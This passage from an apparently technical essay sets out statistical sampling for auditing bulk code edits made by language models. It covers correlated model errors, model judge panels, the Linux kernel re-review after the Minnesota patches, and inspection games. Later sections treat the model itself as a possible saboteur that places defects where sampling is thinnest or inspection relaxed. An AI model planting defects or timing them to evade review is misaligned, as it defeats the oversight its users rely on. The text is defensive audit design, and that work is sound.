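Dividing n by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent edits that would give an equally precise estimate. With 30 files of ten edits each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect D is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 edits have an effective sample size of about 81.

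Reading more edits in the same files helps less and less, because the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ. With 30 files and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 100, even if each file contains a thousand edits.

*Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* (Hund, Bedrick and Pagano, 2015) defines ρ as σ²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rates across groups. For example, if one file in every 30 has 30% of its edits wrong and the other files have no defects, the overall defect rate is 1% and ρ is about 0.29.

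### How often a clustered sample comes up clean

The design effect describes the spread of an estimate. To find the chance of a clean sample, a team needs a model of how the defect rate varies from file to file. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues use the beta-binomial model, in which each group's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The probability that m edits in one file are all right is then a product of m terms, with j running from 0 to m − 1:

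P(file clean) = Π [1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + jρ)]

Each term is the chance that an edit is correct given that the previous j edits in the same file were correct. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, the chance is 0.99 for the first edit, 0.993 for the second and 0.998 for the tenth, because each correct edit is evidence that the file has a low error rate. The product of the ten terms, 0.9576, is the chance that all ten edits in a file are correct. The chance that 30 such files contain no errors is 0.9576³⁰, or 27%, compared with 5% for 300 independent edits.

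The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, always for a large lot that is 1% defective.

| ρ | Effective size of 30 files × 10 edits | Chance of a clean sample | Files of 10 needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5% | 30 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 12% | 43 |
| 0.3 | 81 | 27% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 41% | 103 |
| 1 | 30 | 74% | 299 |

At ρ = 0.3, the team would have to read 700 edits to get the protection that 299 independent edits give.

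The effective sample size is a rough guide to the chance of a clean sample. A sample of 81 independent edits would be clean 44% of the time, but the beta-binomial model gives 27% for the 300 clustered edits. The shape of the distribution also matters. In the lot where one file in 30 has all the defects, ρ is almost the same, but a sample of 30 files with ten edits each is clean 37% of the time. Hund and colleagues found that the choice of distribution made little difference in their simulations, but they studied rates between 55% and 95%. The table is therefore approximate for defects as rare as 1%.

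The harder problem is finding ρ. Hund and colleagues give a formula that estimates it from an earlier sample:

σ² = (m × s² − p(1 − p))/(m − 1)

Here s is the standard deviation of the defect rates observed in the sampled files. The formula corrects for chance because rates from small samples vary even when the files are alike. Suppose a previous audit read ten edits in each of 30 files and found five defects in one file, two in each of two others and none in the rest. The overall defect rate is 3% and s² is 0.0104, so the formula gives σ² = 0.0084, and ρ is about 0.29.

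A sample with no defects gives no estimate of ρ. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues had to exclude such samples when they tested their estimator. They also found that a plan can exceed its stated risks when the true correlation is higher than the planner assumed, especially if the plan uses few groups. A team with no earlier data should therefore assume a high ρ or avoid the problem by sampling individual edits.

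### Spreading the draw

The simplest remedy is to sample more files and read fewer edits in each. With one edit per file, the design effect is 1, whatever the value of ρ.

Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues calculated what spreading the draw would cost for a health programme in Rwanda. Its community health workers each keep records on 40 to 60 households, and supervisors wanted to know whether the records were accurate. The plan had to reject an area with 25% wrong records and accept one with 5%, each with a risk of at most 10%. With ρ = 0.1, surveyors could meet that standard in several ways:

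| Workers sampled | Households per worker | Households in all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 |

The last plan is impossible, since no worker has 68 households. If reaching each worker's area cost $500 and each household another $10, the cheapest plan would be three workers with 15 households each, at $1,950. Twenty workers with one household each would cost $10,200.

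Other surveys also compromise. *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition* tests three designs, including 67 clusters of three children and 33 clusters of six. Both of these examine about 200 children, but at the highest correlation tested, 0.25, the design effect formula makes them equivalent to about 134 and 88 independent children.

Moving between files is much cheaper than moving between villages, so a code audit can usually spread its sample further. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to understand a file and two minutes to judge each edit in it. Minimising the time per effective edit gives:

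m = √(5/2 × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

For ρ = 0.3, the optimum is 2.4 edits per file, so she should read two or three. Each effective edit then takes about 5.9 minutes, compared with 7 minutes if she reads one edit per file and more than 9 if she reads ten.

If files have different numbers of edits, the team can draw each file with a probability proportional to its number of edits, then read the same number of edits in each file drawn. Every edit then has an equal chance of selection, so the team doesn't need to weight the results.

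### Grouping edits by pattern

The important clusters of defects in a bulk edit may span multiple files. If a model mishandles calls to one method, the wrong edits will appear wherever the program calls that method. A team can group the edits by pattern and read some from each group.

The placeholder script for finding unusual edits can also form these groups, but it should compare some of the surrounding code as well as the changed line. `long id = account.getId();` is right at most sites but leaves a fault if the next line writes the identifier into a four-byte field. If the script compares only the changed line, it puts the correct and faulty sites in the same group. If it compares the whole function, nearly every edit may get its own group.

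Suppose a lot of 10,000 edits contains 9,400 that fall into 40 patterns and 600 that match no other edit. A simple random sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of missing a 50-edit pattern entirely. The team could instead review five edits from each pattern and 100 of the unmatched ones, which would cover every pattern with the same sample size.

Correlation makes those five readings more useful. If every edit in a pattern is wrong, the first reading reveals it. If half are wrong, five readings catch a wrong edit 97% of the time, but if one in ten is wrong, only 41% of the time. Five clean readings are therefore strong evidence only if the edits in the group tend to be right or wrong together. Without that assumption, they are compatible with a defect rate of up to 45%. To estimate the rate for the whole lot, the team has to weight each group by its size, as with Bloomberg's strata.

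When reviewers find a defect, searching the whole lot for the same pattern removes more wrong edits if the defects share causes. The table assumes that 100 of the 10,000 edits are wrong, and that reviewers read a random sample of 294, recognise every defect in it and then find every other defect of the same kind in the lot.

| Kinds of defect | Wrong edits of each kind | Wrong edits left, on average |
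|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 4 | 25 | 47 |
| 10 | 10 | 74 |
| 100 | 1 | 97 |

All four lots have the same defect rate and the same 5% chance of a clean sample. The audit usually leads to a clean lot when there is only one kind of defect, but it barely changes a lot with a hundred unrelated defects. In either case, the team needs a fresh random sample to certify the corrected lot.

### Different models make the same mistakes

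Using a second model from another company may not prevent repeated mistakes, because different models also tend to be wrong in the same places. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random guesses would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their makers and designs differed.

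Programs show a similar overlap. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents in three programming languages. Each program ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures had been independent.

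One mistake in geometry was especially common. The specification referred to the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Combining programs still cut the average number of failures, from 387 to 131, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three. But 68% of the groups never failed, so the rest failed on an average of about 416 inputs. When two of the three programs share a mistake, they outvote the correct one.

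Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same limit on 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the prompt or the programming language.

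Researchers have also applied the design effect formula to panels of models that judge other models' work. Verdicts on the same item are like edits in the same file, so n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers.

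| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three newest models were each right more than 90% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. Adding weaker models can make a panel more varied without making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone.

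### When one model reviews another

Shared errors are a problem for a model reviewer because it may miss exactly the mistakes that the writer made. Suppose the writer gets 2% of edits wrong, and the reviewer would get 2% wrong if it wrote them itself. Suppose also that it misses a mistake whenever it would have made one at the same site. If their errors were independent, it would miss only 2% of the writer's mistakes. With an error correlation of 0.56, both models would go wrong at 1.14% of the sites:

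0.02² + 0.56 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0114

The reviewer would then catch only 43% of the writer's mistakes, down from 98%. The correlation of 0.56 comes from judging pairs of answers, so it may be quite different for code edits.

Using a different model does not reliably solve this. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's without running them, and could rewrite them.

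| Writer | Wrong solutions | Claude's review | GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | fixed 3, broke 3 | fixed 3, broke 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | fixed 26, broke 5 | fixed 21, broke 6 |

GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's mistakes than Claude did, and it broke many more correct solutions. Claude was the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's work, but GPT-5.5 also fixed most of its own mistakes. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was reviewing another model's work, although ten wrong solutions are too few to be sure.

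*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers better evidence for mixing models, but with the same ambiguity. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Song also reports that the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, so nobody can fully check them.

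A team therefore shouldn't multiply the miss rates of two models as if they were independent. If each misses 30% of the defects, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. The team should have people read a random sample of the edits that both models approved, and do the same even when a larger panel approves unanimously. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, although people also disagree on some of those questions.

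## The Linux kernel re-review: defects placed on purpose

The mistakes in the earlier cases were accidents, even when several models made the same ones. Someone who plants a defect can choose where to put it and what it looks like with the audit plan in mind. In 2021, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, learned that University of Minnesota researchers had knowingly submitted flawed patches. They then re-read every old contribution from the university that they knew of, hundreds in all. Reading everything was a sound choice because a sample large enough to measure ordinary errors will probably miss a single planted one.

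### What 435 readings found

The Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers who advise the Linux Foundation, reported the results on 5 May 2021, two weeks after the re-review began. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) quotes the report's scope as all known earlier kernel commits from the authors of the university's research. There were 435, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* lists what the reviewers concluded about them:

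| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of a fix | 39 |
| Incorrect, but a later commit had fixed it | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The two incorrect groups total 64 commits, or 14.7%. Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases and led the re-review, gives about 20% in *Trust and the Linux kernel* (2025). His figure seems to count all 86 commits outside the first row, including the 22 that nobody had found to be wrong.

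None of the 64 appears to have been sabotage. According to Kroah-Hartman, the board confirmed that maintainers had rejected every deliberately vulnerable patch when it first arrived. *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021) distinguishes those patches from the ones that the re-review found to be "unintentionally flawed". The code in one of the flawed commits failed to release all its memory after an error, according to a notice from Kroah-Hartman.

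Kroah-Hartman calls the university's patches very poor, but 14.7% may not be unusual for the kernel. His figures show that 17% of kernel commits in 2021 fixed earlier commits. This suggests that errors are common in the kernel and that a planted defect would have been among many ordinary ones, although 17% isn't a defect rate, because one faulty commit can need several fixes.

### Why the maintainers read everything

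Kroah-Hartman first proposed removing the university's work and restoring only what reviewers could confirm. Edge (2021) reports in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that Kroah-Hartman prepared 190 reversals and set aside another 68 patches that needed manual review. Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, wrote that maintainers now had to "assume the contribution is malicious". In acceptance sampling, by contrast, the team merges the edits that nobody read unless it finds a reason not to in the sample.

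Most of the university's patches stayed in the kernel. The day after the proposal, Cook (2021) wrote for the board in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* that the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith, but that the review would continue. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports 37 reversals in the end.

Morris (2021), in *Rethinking the acceptance policy for "trivial" patches*, gives the clearest reason for reading everything. The maintainers didn't know how far the experiment had gone and couldn't rely on the researchers' account of it. He therefore concluded that they had to audit all the known contributions, even though he thought it likely that nothing more was wrong.

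Morris's argument rules out reading only the patches that the researchers had identified, but it doesn't address random samples. A random sample would not have depended on the researchers' word, but it would have been a poor way to find one hidden defect. By reading 19 commits at random, the maintainers would have had a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 64 faulty ones, but only a 4.4% chance (19 in 435) of drawing any particular commit. To raise that second chance to 95%, they would have had to read 414 commits, 21 fewer than the full set.

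By Kroah-Hartman's count, 95 developers did the work, so each had fewer than five commits to judge on average. The re-review may have been worthwhile even without the suspicion of sabotage, because it found 39 faults that still needed fixing, about one for every 11 commits. Under Deming's rule, reading every commit is worthwhile if an unfixed fault costs more than about 11 times as much as reading a commit.

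Even a full re-review covers only the contributions on its list. After the board reported, the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added an email address that the board had missed. Its owner had sent four patches, none of which the maintainers had accepted. The 435 verdicts also depend on the reviewers' skill, and a planted defect that fooled one reviewer might fool another. Kroah-Hartman says "We got lucky," even though he takes the rejection of the deliberate patches as evidence that the kernel's process works.

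### What a random draw still guarantees

In a bulk edit made by a language model, the adversary might be an employee with access to the campaign, an outsider who has hidden instructions in text the model reads, or the model itself, if it pursues a goal its users did not give it. The probabilities are the same in each case.

If a team draws n of N edits at random, it reads any given edit with probability n/N, because C(N − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible samples include that edit, and C(N − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) = n/N. The probability is the same for every edit, so an adversary who can't predict or influence the draw gains nothing by placing a defect in one edit rather than another.

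The guarantee is worth little when n/N is small. A sample of 299 edits from the hypothetical lot of 65,000 includes a single planted defect with probability 299/65,000, or 0.46%. If the adversary plants k defects, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ:

| Planted defects | Chance that 299 readings include one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46% |
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 37% |
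| 650 | 95% |

The last row shows the 1% defect rate that the sample was designed to detect. The sample works just as well for deliberate defects, provided the readers recognise them.

The average outgoing quality limit also holds when defects are planted on purpose. If the team reads the whole lot after a failed audit, an adversary can leave no more than about 80 defects in the code on average, however many he plants. But if he needs only one defect, he can plant just one, and the sample will miss it more than 99 times in 100.

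A clean sample should therefore hardly change a team's opinion about sabotage. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody has planted a single defect. After 299 clean readings, that chance is still 0.995%. The absence of ordinary errors from a sample is evidence about the rest of the lot, because a process that makes one error is likely to make more, whereas a saboteur doesn't need to repeat the defect.

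### Choosing the site and the defect

If the team stratifies its sample, the adversary can plant a defect in the stratum sampled at the lowest rate. At Bloomberg, Neyman allocation assigned 91 of the 294 Python pull requests to the sample, but only 209 of the 2,039 C++ ones, where ordinary defects are rare. A defect planted in the C++ code would have had a 10.3% chance of being in the sample, compared with 12.9% in a simple random sample of the same size.

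Rules that relax inspection after a good record create a similar opening. The worst case for Dodge's continuous plan was a process that made no mistakes during full inspection and only mistakes afterwards. A factory would do this only through very bad luck, but an adversary could do it on purpose. An adversary could also wait to introduce defects until a workflow qualifies for reduced inspection under the military standard, or a Meta runbook qualifies for a looser risk threshold. Edge makes the related point that a kernel maintainer might look less closely at a small fix because it came from a university address.

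The adversary can also choose a defect that readers tend to miss. The detection rate, s, is usually an average over many kinds of defect, so it can overstate the chance of catching one planted on purpose. In the API-migration experiment, the typical-input test's detection rate fell from 59% to 1% when the researchers chose fragments to get past it.

If the team reads a fraction f of a stratum and has a chance s of recognising a planted defect in an edit it reads, its chance of catching a planted defect there is f × s. With f = 10% and s = 0.5, the team misses the defect 95% of the time.

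### The inspection game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited time decides what to check, and an adversary who knows the plan decides where to break the rules.

For a bulk edit, suppose that a planted defect in stratum h would do harm vₕ if it got through, that the team reads a fraction fₕ of the stratum, and that readers recognise the defect with probability sₕ. The expected harm from planting one defect there is:

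vₕ(1 − fₕsₕ)

The adversary picks the stratum where this value is largest. The inspector therefore chooses the fractions that make the largest value as small as possible, without exceeding the budget:

minimise the largest vₕ(1 − fₕsₕ), where N₁f₁ + N₂f₂ + … ≤ n

To solve this, the team picks a target level of harm, L, and works out how much of each stratum it must read to keep the expected harm there down to L:

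fₕ = (1 − L/vₕ)/sₕ

If vₕ is already below L, the stratum needs no readings. The team then lowers L until the readings use up the budget or some stratum would need more readings than it has items.

Take a hypothetical lot of 10,000 edits in three strata, with enough time for 1,000 readings:

| Stratum | Edits | Harm from one planted defect | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 200 | $1,000,000 | 0.8 |
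| Data processing | 1,800 | $300,000 | 0.6 |
| Display text | 8,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 |

At L = $220,000, the team has to read (1 − 0.22)/0.8, or 97.5%, of the access-control edits and (1 − 0.733)/0.6, or 44.4%, of the data-processing edits. That is 195 and 800 readings, which leaves five of the 1,000 unused. The next table shows the expected harm from a defect planted in each stratum under this plan and under two others that use all 1,000.

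| Readings (access / data / display) | Access control | Data processing | Display text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 180 / 800 (proportional) | $920,000 | $282,000 | $19,000 |
| 195 / 805 / 0 (game) | $220,000 | $219,500 | $20,000 |
| 200 / 800 / 0 (all access control first) | $200,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 |

Under the proportional plan, the adversary would attack access control and expect to do $920,000 of damage. The game plan cuts the worst case by about three quarters, to $220,000, with the same number of readings. It also makes the two dangerous strata almost equally attractive to the adversary. The last plan reads all the access-control edits and uses the remaining readings on data processing, and its worst case is the same as the game plan's. A team that can't solve the game could do about as well by reading the most dangerous stratum in full.

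With 1,200 readings, the team could lower the worst case to $200,000 by reading all the access-control edits and 1,000 of the data-processing ones. Reading more edits would not lower it further, because readers still miss a fifth of the planted defects in access control. The team would have to raise the detection rate there, perhaps with a second reader or better tests.

The detection rates are also the least certain numbers in the example. Each should be the rate for the defect that readers are most likely to miss, which the team may not know. If the adversary used a kind of defect that access-control readers recognised only 20% of the time, the expected harm there would be $800,000 even after a full reading. The harms are guesses too, though only their ratios affect how the team should divide its readings.

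The game plan assigns no readings to display text, so the audit can no longer estimate the defect rate for the whole lot. A team also worried about ordinary mistakes needs a separate random sample of display text.

Inspection games began with arms control. In 1962, Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed an inspector who has fewer inspections than the other side has chances to cheat. For code edits, the smallest version has two successive batches and enough readers for only one. If the team always reads the same batch, an adversary will put the defects in the other.

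Suppose the team gains one point for a caught defect and loses one for a missed defect, and a full reading always finds the defect. The team should then read the first batch with probability 1/3. It favours the second batch because an adversary who has waited and sees that the readers are still free will plant nothing. Whichever batch the adversary targets, the team loses a third of a point on average, compared with one point if it follows a predictable rule.

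### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses random samples to check whether a state still has the nuclear material it has declared. A state that has diverted some may have falsified the containers. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a weapon, so its inspectors need to detect a loss of that size.

The standard formula for the number of containers to check is:

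n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and d is the number of containers that the state would have to falsify to obtain 8 kilograms. For a hypothetical store of 1,000 containers and β = 5%, the exact numbers are:

| Plutonium in each container | Containers to empty (d) | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 16 | 170 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 527 |
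| 8 kg | 1 | 950 |

Checking a sample of containers works reasonably well when a state would have to empty many of them to get enough material. When one container holds enough, inspectors have to check nearly all of them. A planted defect in code is usually like the second case, because one defect can be enough.

A state could also take 8 grams from each of the 1,000 containers. Any container the inspectors chose would be short, but only a precise measurement would show it. The agency therefore makes quick measurements on many items and precise ones on a few. Similarly, a software team can run automatic checks on every edit and have people spend more time on a smaller number.

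Safeguards are meant to deter diversion as well as detect it, and a modest chance of detection can deter someone who has a lot to lose. Suppose an adversary gains g from a defect that gets through and loses b if caught. Planting the defect is worthwhile only if g(1 − fs) is greater than b × fs. If b is nine times g, a 10% chance of detection removes the incentive. That might restrain an employee who would lose a career, or a university that would lose its standing with the kernel's maintainers. An anonymous contributor has much less to lose, and it is unclear what penalty would deter a language model.

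### Elections and stored files

Election officials can use small samples to detect deliberate tampering because changing the result usually means changing many ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's records until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

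Suppose one of two candidates wins by 20,000 votes out of a million in the machine count. Switching a record from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so at least 10,000 records must be wrong if the other candidate actually won. That is 1% of the ballots, and a random sample of 299 would include at least one wrong record 95% of the time, wherever the adversary had made the changes. If the reported margin were only 200 votes, 100 wrong records could reverse the result, and the sample would have to be about 29,500. At a margin of one or two votes, officials would have to count every ballot.

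Auditors of stored files can force an adversary to do widespread damage. A company that keeps a large file with a storage provider may want to check that the file is intact without downloading it. Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues published a method in 2007 in which the owner asks the provider to prove that it still holds randomly chosen blocks. If the provider has lost 1% of the file's blocks, a challenge covering 460 randomly chosen blocks detects the loss 99% of the time. By itself, such a challenge would nearly always miss the loss of a single block.

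Also in 2007, Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski combined such checks with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data so that the owner can rebuild the file when some of it is missing. With an ideal code that can rebuild the file from any 90% of its blocks, the loss of one block doesn't matter. An adversary would have to damage more than 10% of the blocks to destroy the file, and 29 random checks would detect that about 95% of the time.

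A program has no general equivalent of a vote margin or an error-correcting code. One wrong comparison in an access check can expose every record behind it, even if every other edit is correct. Engineers can add some redundancy by requiring two separate checks, in different files, before anyone sees a private record. An adversary would then have to plant a defect in both, which is harder, but the team would still have to read about 78% of the lot to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the two defects.

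### Freezing, drawing and reading

Freezing the edits before the draw matters even more when there may be an adversary. If someone can change an edit after learning which ones the reviewers will read, the n/N guarantee no longer holds, because the adversary can put the defect in an edit that nobody will open. To freeze the edits, the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the complete, ordered list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Before the merge, a script should confirm that the code going in matches the list. An edit added later has no chance of being sampled, much as the patches from the unlisted Minnesota address had no chance of being among the 435.

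The draw must be unpredictable until the list is frozen. A random-number generator produces its sequence from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the list can work out the sample. The team must therefore choose the seed after the freeze, and record it so that others can repeat the draw. Colorado's officials generate their seed by rolling ten-sided dice in public. A software team could do the same, or use a number that a public randomness service will issue at a time announced in advance.

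Nobody should be able to try several random seeds and keep the most convenient one. Suppose an insider has planted 20 defects among 10,000 edits, and the team will read 1,000. A single random sample misses all 20 defects about 12% of the time, but an insider who privately draws twenty samples has a more than 90% chance of getting at least one that misses them all.

Neither precaution raises the 0.46% chance of catching a single defect with 299 readings. To raise it, the team has to read every site where one defect could do serious harm. If 1,300 of the 65,000 edits were at such sites, reading them at two minutes each would take about 43 hours, compared with more than 2,100 hours for all 65,000. The person who ran the campaign should not be one of the readers, and at least two people should read each edit independently if the likely defects are hard to see.

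Someone other than the author of the edits also has to decide which sites belong in that group. The decision should depend on what the code can reach when it runs, because an adversary can describe a dangerous edit as a tidy-up. According to Kroah-Hartman, almost all the Minnesota patches changed error-handling code in obscure drivers, which a reviewer might easily have ranked as unimportant. But drivers usually run with the kernel's full privileges, so a fault in an obscure one can affect the whole machine. If engineers can restrict what a component can reach, fewer sites need a full reading.
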